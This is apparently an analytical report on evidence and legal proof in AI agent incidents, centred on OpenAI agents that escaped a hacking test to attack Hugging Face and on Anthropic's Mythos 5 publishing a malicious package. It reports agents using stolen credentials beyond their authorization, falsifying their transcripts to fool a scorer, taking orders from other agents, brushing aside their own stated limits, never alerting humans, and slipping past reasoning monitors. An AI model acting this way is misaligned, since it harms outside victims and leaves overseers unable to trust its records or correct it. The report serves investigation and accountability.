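*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the records an investigator needs to explain why an agent caused harm. It groups the possible causes into three kinds: how people built the system, the situation it was working in, and errors in the agent's understanding or decisions. The paper recommends that developers and the companies that use agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request so that they can test these explanations. Public incident databases are a poor substitute because reporting to them is voluntary, so they usually lack sensitive material such as the model's written reasoning.

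A saved system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, can help show whether the model was following a human instruction or acting on its own. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. From the conversations alone, a reader might have concluded that the model had gone wrong by itself. xAI then said that a change to the system prompt had directed Grok to respond in a particular way on a political topic. A court could check that explanation against the saved prompt and a history of its edits, but without them it would have to rely on the company's word.

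The same care applies to scaffolding, the code around the model that assembles its input, passes its commands to tools and returns the results. Ezell and colleagues point out that an agent can fail because it does not receive all the error messages. Suppose a server's reply ends with "access forbidden" and the scaffolding cuts that part off. The server's log would suggest that the agent ignored a warning, while the transcript would show that it never received one. A developer should therefore keep both what the tool returned and what reached the model.

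An ordinary repair can erase old records. On 6 July OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the software service, which wiped the messages that agents had left on the earlier board. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old service's storage when it took that service offline on 5 July. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the wipe and no board messages from 26 June to 6 July. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in those same weeks, so the state has good reason to ask for the preserved storage.

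### How complete the METR data were

The researchers from METR and Redwood began with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI soon added about 200 more. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers took random messages from the agents' board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Most of the messages about Hugging Face came from agents whose transcripts they did not have. When OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, it found that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

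OpenAI then used a much simpler rule, providing transcripts of any run in the test that had touched the main board during the incident. There were about 1,200, some of which the researchers already had. Wijk and colleagues did not learn that agents had altered some of the transcripts until they had this larger set. A claimant who receives a few hundred transcripts from a defendant should ask how the defendant chose them and run the same kind of tracing test.

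The researchers again traced 100 random messages, this time using the final set of about 1,300 transcripts. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely or certain author for six more, but could not place the last one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95 per cent of the board's messages, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity there. Because the sample is small, 93 successes are compatible, by the usual statistical formula, with a true rate from about 86 to 97 per cent.

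Resets deleted some of the missing activity. Each agent ran its commands inside a container, a closed software environment. A reset returned the container and the agent's memory to an earlier state and deleted the recent part of the transcript. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets deleted 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the board. One agent sent two of the 100 sampled messages during such a deleted period, and later noted in its reasoning that it saw messages it did not remember sending. Other activity is missing because the transcripts end too early.

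The researchers worked from a copy of the board that OpenAI made on 20 July. It contained about 1.2 million relevant entries, most of them fragments of larger files, which the researchers reassembled into about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95 per cent of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the software service. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services. The researchers saw agents try to edit or delete board messages but saw none succeed. However, agents had gained administrator access by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, but they cannot rule it out.

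A record that is 90 per cent complete is enough to show that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, since hundreds of transcripts show the same thing. It is weaker evidence that no person directed them, because a single instruction in the missing 10 per cent would disprove that claim. The gaps seem to come mostly from resets and cut-off files rather than from anyone's choice, which makes a hidden instruction less likely.

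A more serious weakness is that no human read most of this material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They missed a large amount of data for an early chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have caught it. The figure of 700 attacking agents comes from this sorting by AI agents. A passage that a human expert has read in full would be much harder for the other side to challenge.

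### The missing times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI told the researchers that it did not have the time and computing power to reconstruct them. Those missing times matter because staff's ability to stop the agents may have depended on whether an action came before or after an alert.

Wijk and colleagues estimated the time of each step from the moments when an agent saw the real time, for instance when it asked the computer for the date. They spaced the steps in between evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 15:00 at step 160, this method puts step 130 at 14:30. But if step 101 was a download that took 50 minutes, the other 59 steps all happened in the last ten minutes, and step 130 took place at about 14:55.

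To check the method, the researchers hid known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates fell within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. This test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and a hidden one usually has close neighbours. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. The researchers' times were right to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the clock, and to within a few minutes for the ten they had estimated.

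The reconstructed times are accurate enough to show that the agents broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI's alert on 19 July, which came eight days later. They could not settle whether an engineer had two minutes to react, and they could be wrong by hours near the start or end of a run. A court would want the original server logs for those moments. Crash investigators have the advantage of vehicle recorders designed to log events in sequence.

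### Transcripts that agents altered

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent made the record differ from what had happened. The agents did this because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and check how they had solved the task. Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people.

The researchers do not think the alterations change their main findings. Every case they found was a small test and easy to spot. They looked for subtler or larger changes and found none, and they argue that if agents had managed serious tampering, the search would probably have found some moderately severe cases too. They expect the true number of altered transcripts to be somewhat above 96, because their search missed at least one case they knew about. They also concede that highly successful tampering might leave no trace in the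 transcript.

The argument about middling cases is reasonable, but it would not reassure a judge whose case depended on one particular line. A party that relies on a single action should find a second record of it on a machine the agent could not reach. The agents' instructions are more reliable evidence, because the alterations were to the records of actions and their results. The agents also do not appear to have tried to falsify their written reasoning, though that reasoning may not accurately explain why they acted.

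The alterations could also be evidence against OpenAI under the deception provision of California's SB 53. The provision's exclusion for evaluations might not help OpenAI, because this was a test of hacking rather than of deception. OpenAI could reply that the alterations were small experiments aimed at a check that did not exist, and that they subverted nothing and did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

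### What a hash chain can and cannot show

A developer can use a hash chain to make later changes to a log visible. A hash function turns any text into a short string that works as a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. In a chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. The fingerprints in this invented example have four characters, but real ones are much longer.

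| Entry | Text | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 Agent starts, internet access off | none | 4c1e |
| 2 | 14:31 Agent connects to an outside server | 4c1e | b907 |
| 3 | 14:50 Engineer opens the alert | b907 | 2fa5 |

Each entry's fingerprint is computed from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint, which it contains. Suppose the developer, embarrassed by the 19-minute delay, later changes 14:31 to 14:48. Entry 2's fingerprint changes, say to 61d3, but entry 3 still contains b907, so anyone who checks will see the mismatch. The developer could put 61d3 into entry 3, but that would change entry 3's own fingerprint, 2fa5.

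This helps only if someone else has a copy of 2fa5. If the developer sent it to a regulator or an insurer at 14:50, the altered log will not match their copy. If nobody outside has it, a person who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint to make a false chain look consistent. They could also delete entry 3, and the first two entries would still fit together.

A chain also cannot prove that an entry was true when the computer wrote it. Suppose internet access was on at 14:02, but the software recorded "off" because it took that from the agent's instructions. The chain would preserve the error. It would also have preserved the alterations in the OpenAI transcripts, because the agents falsified results before the system stored them. Agents also tried to rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts, which a chain could have exposed, but Wijk and colleagues found no case where they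 succeeded. A chain doesn't reveal an event that nobody logged, either. A developer needs other records, preferably kept by someone else, to catch false or missing entries.

### The victim's records

Hugging Face published its technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, a month before OpenAI's report. The account reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's accompanying replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613.

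While working to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the rented server they had used as a base. It then matched the actions in those logs with records from its own platform. The platform records are more independent, since the agents had full control of the rented server and could have altered its contents. The agents also gained full control of at least one machine at Hugging Face, so logs that the company stored elsewhere would be stronger evidence. Hugging Face relied on what OpenAI had already published about the agents' escape from the sandbox, so its account doesn't independently confirm the escape.

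The two companies' records agree in several ways that would be hard to explain by chance. The credentials match, and both investigations found the same outside storage account. The replay shows the attack spiking on 11 July, the same day that traffic on the agents' board peaked, according to Wijk and colleagues. Both sets of records show the agents losing access on 13 July. Even if OpenAI had lost every transcript, Hugging Face's evidence could still have connected the attack to an OpenAI server.

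The count of 17,613 actions is easy to misuse, because most of them failed and "went nowhere", as Hugging Face told Fortune (2026), and the earliest took place before the agents had got into Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the technical account, said that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out. A search of the log for deletions would therefore find commands that deleted nothing. What the agents reached is better evidence of harm. According to the summary, the only customer content they reached was five datasets, all apparently linked to hacking tests.

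The victim's records are weakest as evidence of who was giving the orders. Hugging Face wrote of "the agent", while OpenAI's records show about 700 agents. Hugging Face could not see the attacker's instructions, so it had to infer the motive from what the attacker looked for. A victim can prove that somebody crossed the limit and did damage, but it depends on the developer for evidence that no human was directing the attack.

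In September 2026, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described another set of records, which outside researchers had recovered from the public internet. The agents had stored pieces of code in almost a million links on a public link-shortening service, where each link led to the next. The researchers followed the links and rebuilt more than 80,000 pieces of code. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched what it had found in its own investigation, although it had not known about this list of links. The links are useful as evidence because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face controlled them. They also stayed online for over two months after the attack, even though Swarm traces reports that the agents tried to delete evidence. A claimant who gets nothing from the developer might still find evidence of much of the attack on other companies' servers.

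### What "we found no others" is worth

A defendant will often want to prove that something did not happen, such as a second escape. Anthropic's experience shows how hard this is. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it disclosed three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it noticed a group of runs with internet access that the search had missed. One of those runs contained a fourth incident, from January.

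Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including all those from the team that runs its hacking tests and many from training and other evaluations. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

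This search provides much better evidence than the first, but finding the four known incidents is a weak test of it. A search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴), and one that caught 70 per cent would do so 24 per cent of the time. The four incidents were also alike, since each involved internet access during a hacking test from the same outside partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. An agent that broke into a machine on Anthropic's internal network without using a public address might never have reached the second stage.

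The choice of reviewer also affects which incidents are found. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the most serious incident, because Claude's reasoning led them to mistake the environment for a simulation. The monitors were a different tool from the search, but Claude could make the same mistake when it reviews transcripts.

Anthropic could not fix this by having people check a sample. If they read 3,000 random transcripts from the 472 million that the first stage set aside and found nothing, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained an incident. That would still allow for up to about 470,000 incidents. It would be better for an outsider to plant a few hundred realistic incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search catches. If it caught nearly all of them,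 "we found no others" would be strong evidence, at least for those kinds of incident and those transcripts.

The same test applies when a developer reports that it searched its records and found no employee who had told the agent to attack. A judge should ask which records the developer searched, and whether the search would have found a vague instruction such as "get the answers however you can". Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident dates and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR's findings should be stronger evidence than another search by Anthropic, because METR can ask employees about instructions that don't appear in any transcript.

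## When a court will accept computer records and expert analysis

A judge decides which evidence a jury may consider. The Federal Rules of Evidence would govern a federal hacking prosecution or an FTC suit in federal court. California's suit and LASST's are in a state court, which uses California's Evidence Code. The two sets of rules are similar on computer records but differ on new scientific methods, and that difference could determine whether an expert on AI behaviour can testify.

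### Getting one transcript admitted

A claimant in federal court might offer the transcript of an agent that broke into Hugging Face. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. The transcript would easily pass that test because it contains the agent's instructions and the commands it ran. A judge may still exclude relevant evidence if the risk of misleading or unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value. OpenAI might raise that objection to the more dramatic passages. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent that found the message board wrote "OH MY GOD!" and "We've found other agents!" A judge would more likely warn jurors not to read too much into such lines than exclude them.

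The claimant must also authenticate the transcript, which takes only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the claimant says it is. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party do this by describing the system that made the record and showing that it "produces an accurate result". An OpenAI engineer could explain how the company's software stores each command and its output. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can give that explanation in a written certificate instead of coming to court. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for copies. If OpenAI copied 1,300 transcripts onto a drive, a technician could certify that each copy had the same hash as its original. A claimant may not need either certificate, because courts usually accept documents from a company's own files as genuine when an opponent uses them against the company.

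A genuine record can still be wrong. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, notes that a party can challenge the reliability of computer output even after someone has certified it. The wording of Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the line between authenticity and reliability, a criticism discussed in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. In one of the transcripts that OpenAI's agents altered, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", which came from a hidden command. The transcript is the genuine file from OpenAI's system, but it misreports what the computer did. A judge would probably admit this transcript, or one with gaps, and let the jury decide how far to trust it.

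The committee has drafted a stricter rule for deepfakes, Rule 901(c). It covers text as well as video, so it arguably applies to an agent's false entry in its own transcript. Under the draft, a party that challenges an item as the work of generative AI must first offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party relying on the item must then prove that it is more likely than not authentic. A challenger would need evidence about the particular transcript, and the fact that agents altered about 7 per cent of transcripts probably wouldn't be enough.

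The committee is holding this draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

### Hearsay and business records

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made it. The federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so output that a machine produces by itself is generally not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a pin and coordinate label that Google Earth had automatically added to a map were not hearsay. If a person had typed the label, it would have been hearsay.

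A transcript mixes human and machine material, so a judge may have to treat its parts differently.

| Part of the transcript | Is it hearsay? |
|---|---|
| Instructions from staff | Usually not. They show what the agent was told to do, and an order is neither true nor false. |
| The model's written reasoning | Probably not, because no person wrote it. |
| Commands and automatic results | No. |
| A web page or email that the agent downloaded | Yes, if a person wrote it and a party offers it to prove what it says. |
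| An engineer's comment on the run | Yes, if OpenAI offers it to prove what it says, unless an exception applies. |

The main hearsay exception for company documents is Rule 803(6), on business records. It covers a record made at about the time of an event by someone with knowledge of it, as a regular practice of the business. The other side can keep the record out by showing that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy. OpenAI's on-call staff wrote in June that nobody needed to stop a run in which agents were misusing the software service. If OpenAI offered that entry to prove that the run was under control, it would have to show that staff routinely kept such notes. If California offered it against OpenAI, the entry would be easier to admit because it is the company's own statement.

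A company's accident report is harder to fit into this exception. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement about a crash as a business record, because the railway's business was running trains and the statement was mainly useful in litigation. OpenAI's technical report has a similar problem. Opponents could quote its findings against the company, but OpenAI would have to call witnesses to prove any that help its own case.

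California's courts reach much the same results. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that images and data from an automatic red-light camera were not hearsay. It also applied the Evidence Code's presumption that a printout accurately represents the data in the computer. That presumption covers only the printing, so a printout can satisfy it and still show a false time that the computer had stored.

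### The Post Office convictions

English courts went much further and presumed that the computer had worked correctly. The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, built by Fujitsu, could show money missing from a branch when none was. The Post Office prosecuted many of the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the faulty system, according to the Law Gazette.

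Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England to show that a computer was working properly before they relied on its records. Parliament's repeal of this safeguard took effect just as the prosecutions began. After that, courts presumed that the computer had worked unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't.

A subpostmaster could rebut the presumption in theory, but Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains that subpostmasters were neither computer experts nor forensic accountants. The Post Office and Fujitsu also held the data that would have revealed the faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010. The turning point came in a 2019 civil case, when the subpostmasters' lawyers obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors. The High Court found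 that bugs could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. In 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions by statute.

Reform of the presumption has been slower. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views in January 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing section 69 back, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March she proposed replacing the presumption with a new scheme for testing computer evidence. Lord Beamish, who supported her, complained that the government had put the issue in the "too hard to deal with" category. A minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal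 presumption on computer evidence*. The presumption was still in force during the March debate.

US courts have no equally broad presumption, but the low threshold for authentication can have a similar effect if only one side can inspect the system. Suppose a log shows that an engineer's account opened a connection to Hugging Face, and prosecutors charge the engineer. OpenAI's agents shared logins and forged administrator credentials, so an agent might have opened the connection, but the engineer could prove that only with the employer's records. A victim would be in the same position if a developer's log showed that its agent had never left the sandbox. In either case, a judge could order the developer to hand over its raw logs and list of known faults before deciding how much weight to give the record.

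### The test for expert evidence

Expert evidence faces a higher threshold than records. Under federal Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether a method can be tested and has been, how often it is wrong, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it, though no single factor is decisive.

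An invented example shows how these questions would apply to a new way of studying AI behaviour. A claimant's expert writes a program that flags transcripts in which a person changed the agent's orders during the run. It flags 74 of 1,300, and the expert wants to testify that staff redirected dozens of agents.

The expert could test the method by inserting realistic orders into some transcripts, leaving others alone, and counting the program's mistakes. Suppose the program catches 90 per cent of the inserted orders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the transcripts without any. If staff had redirected ten agents, the program would correctly flag about nine of them and wrongly flag about 65 of the other 1,290, so only about one flag in eight would be right. Even if staff had never intervened, the program would still have flagged about 65 transcripts, so the expert's 74 flags are very weak evidence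 that anyone did. A judge should ask for both error rates and then have a person read the flagged passages.

Peer review is less useful here than in medicine. AI researchers often publish first on company websites or as unreviewed papers, and a developer may have replaced a model by the time a journal accepts a study of it. Acceptance among experts is also hard to measure, because many of the people who know the methods best work for AI developers. A judge would therefore have good reason to rely more on testing and error rates. The same questions will arise for resampling, in which an expert repeatedly restarts a model from a chosen point and counts how often it takes each action.

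In California, under *People v. Kelly* (1976), a party offering evidence from a new scientific technique must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique, that the witness is qualified and that the witness followed the correct procedures. The case concerned "voiceprints", which supposedly identified a speaker from a recording. The California Supreme Court doubted that one witness who had built a career on the technique could say impartially whether the whole field accepted it. A researcher testifying about their own method for analysing transcripts could face the same objection.

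A claimant could answer that software for searching transcripts is only a faster way of reading them, not a new scientific technique. The expert would still have to satisfy *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), which requires judges to exclude speculative opinions. A judge rather than a jury would probably try California's suit, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury when the government seeks penalties and an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. The judge may therefore be more willing to hear questionable expert testimony and discount it later.

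### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it is unclear what happens when a party offers an AI system's conclusions without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a person who runs a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. A human expert who matched two faces would have to justify the method. The committee wrote Rule 707 to stop parties from avoiding that duty by leaving the expert out.

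The version published for comment in August 2025 applied Rule 702's four conditions to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Many commentators thought that term too broad. The committee's May 2026 redraft keeps the four conditions but refers to "artificial intelligence". It also requires a party to notify the other side and, ordinarily, to provide an expert to explain how the system "reliably produced the evidence". In "exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

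The redraft wouldn't cover every record of an AI agent. A log of the agent's commands isn't an expert opinion, so only the ordinary rules would apply to it. But if the agent wrote that OpenAI's software service had a flaw that let users see each other's activity, and a claimant offered that statement to prove the flaw existed, Rule 707 would apply because the statement would be used as an expert opinion.

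The committee's draft note says a judge should usually exclude AI output that nobody can explain, unless an expert can describe how the developer trained the system and show, for example with validation studies, that its error rate is low. That exception is especially important for language models, since researchers can seldom trace exactly why a model gave a particular answer. If a judge admits AI output, the note suggests telling jurors not to assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it, which is almost exactly what English courts had assumed about Horizon.

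Critics dispute whether the rule is needed. The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence (Williams, 2026, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). One witness testified to having found no case in which anyone had tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already using AI evidence this way, especially in criminal cases. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, rejected the worry that the rule would encourage such evidence, because "the status quo already allows this" (quoted in Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

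Rule 707 is not law and may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided to hear from technology experts that autumn before putting the redraft out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI evidence project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

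### METR's AI analysts

The investigation by METR and Redwood would test these rules, because the researchers left most of the reading to AI agents. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

The researchers had a good reason for this, since they had only six days. A transcript of three million tokens contains roughly 2.25 million words, which would take a person about 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person nearly a century of full-time work.

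Wijk and colleagues give an example of how the AI analysts' tendency to side with the agents could mislead a court. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change, with a harmless-looking description, to a private Hugging Face repository. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI analyst to check, it answered that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

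The results also depended on how the researchers framed a question. One search found that at least 20 per cent of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave a figure of around 50 per cent. Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors.

If Wijk testified, Rule 702 would apply and Rule 707 would not, because a human expert would be presenting the analysis. Experts may rely on inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably do so. OpenAI could quote the researchers' description of their AI analysts as "often-unreliable". A claimant could reply that the researchers checked some of the work by hand and disclosed its weaknesses. A judge should consider each finding separately. When testifying that agents attacked Hugging Face, the researchers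 could point to transcripts and messages they had read themselves. The figure of 700 attackers came from AI sorting, so it would need a measured error rate. A finding that agents had not tried to deceive people would be weaker still, because the AI analysts readily made excuses for the agents.

A party relying on the AI analysis could repeat it with another developer's model and have people check a random sample of passages from both analyses. The other side would need the transcripts and a comparable model to do the same. Ordinary customers don't have the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI gave the researchers, which had some safeguards removed.

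Lawyers could also question the researchers about their independence. OpenAI commented on drafts, and the researchers changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. The researchers also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They said this worry affected some of their judgement calls, although they stand by their conclusions. An expert appointed by the court or hired by the claimant would have less reason to protect a relationship with developers.

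Nobody can put such questions to the AI analysts, which could matter a great deal in a criminal trial. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court limited prosecutors' ability to present an absent laboratory analyst's findings through another expert, because defendants have a right to confront the witnesses against them. Courts have generally held that this right doesn't cover machine output. A prosecutor who replaced a human analyst with a model might therefore avoid the rule, even though the model's work could need more questioning than the human's.

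## The model's own account of what it was doing

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers call this text the chain of thought, and it may contain the most quotable line in a court case over an escaped agent. Wijk and colleagues report that during the Hugging Face incident, one of OpenAI's agents wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." If an employee had written that in an email and then broken into Hugging Face, the email would have been close to a confession. It is less clear what the sentence proves about a model, or what a model's knowledge proves about OpenAI.

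### Why a court would care what a model knew

The legal question is what people and companies knew. A company generally knows what its employees learn in the course of their work, but a model is not an employee. LASST has to prove that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers, and the agent's sentence would not prove that unless someone at OpenAI had read it before the attack ended. The record of who opened a transcript and when might therefore matter more than anything the agent wrote in it.

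A model's reasoning is still useful as indirect evidence. If an agent restates a restriction correctly, the instruction was clear enough to follow. If the agent attributes a plan to another agent's message, a manager is less likely to have thought of the plan. Reasoning that openly discusses stolen credentials suggests that a monitor reading the text would have caught the attack, which helps a claimant who says that nobody was watching. The model's purpose is also almost an element of the case under California's SB 53, which requires a developer to report some incidents in which a model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its controls. A model that misreported something by mistake would probably not qualify.

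*Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, 2026) argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and calls the OpenAI agents' attack a "conspiracy". A prosecutor could not charge the agents with conspiracy, because the crime requires an agreement between legal persons. But the comparison is only possible because investigators could read the agents' messages and reasoning. Hugging Face's server logs show many of the same commands but none of the discussion.

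### What OpenAI's agents wrote

When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers to search samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended, and found many. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The researchers saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

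The researchers also had an AI analyst list the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| To obtain credentials or infrastructure for general use | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
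| Another agent had assigned the work, or they were dividing it up | 25 |
| To reset the software they were supposed to hack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check this sorting in detail, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The overall picture, that nearly all the agents were trying to pass the test, is more reliable because it fits what they did.

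The 25 agents that mentioned an assignment or a division of labour complicate the third fact, that no person directed the crossing. An agent may have treated a message from another agent as an instruction. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. If that training explains why they obeyed, OpenAI still did not order the attack, but a claimant could argue that it had trained its agents to follow instructions from unfamiliar agents.

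A few agents held back. One refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it should email a real researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). These cases make it harder to argue that the agents could not recognise a limit. They also show that this recognition was a weak safeguard.

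None of the agents told a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it, including one that wrote, "We can notify? No user." That line may be more useful to a claimant than the admissions, because it raises the question of why OpenAI gave the agents no obvious way to report a problem.

A court should read the original text of the agents' reasoning before relying on any of this. OpenAI limited the researchers to 30 verbatim passages, so much of the reasoning in their report is paraphrased, and they marked several places where they were unsure what an agent meant.

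There is good reason to take the admissions seriously, however. The agents falsified some records of their actions but seem to have left their reasoning alone. One of them wondered whether its thoughts were logged. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be a result of training, since OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), developers reward a reasoning model for its final answer and don't directly grade the steps before it, so those steps can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. On this view, the reasoning is more candid than a statement written for investigators would be.

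### How Anthropic changed its account

Anthropic's incidents suggest that a model's reasoning can be wrong about what the model is doing, much as people can deceive themselves in diaries. In the most serious incident, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to hack a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access. The model reached the real internet and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout the incident, the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

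Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), largely accepted those statements. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software and settings around the model. It said the misconfiguration had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. But the account also reported that, early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". The model then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the whole environment was staged.

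In September Anthropic withdrew the inference, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now found biased reasoning and recklessness in its models. They read the evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and they tended to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic did not find that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

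The change matters in court because it affects what a claimant would say the company did wrong. In the July account, the fault was in the network settings, and some of the blame might fall on Irregular, the outside firm that built the test. The September account adds a fault in the model, which makes the company's training decisions relevant. In Mythos 5's final training, Anthropic left out some exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, and it now considers that a mistake.

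The later account also deserves more weight. Anthropic published the first a week after it started looking through transcripts, and it had an obvious interest in blaming a misconfiguration. The second took longer, used more methods and was worse for the company.

### Testing what the model wrote

One of those methods was to show fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run without the earlier context and ask whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies labelled 79 per cent of the results as real. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. It described 72 per cent of the results as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 per cent. The gap was smaller for another model involved in the incidents, an internal research model. Fresh copies of that model read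 66 per cent of the evidence as real, compared with 31 per cent in the original run.

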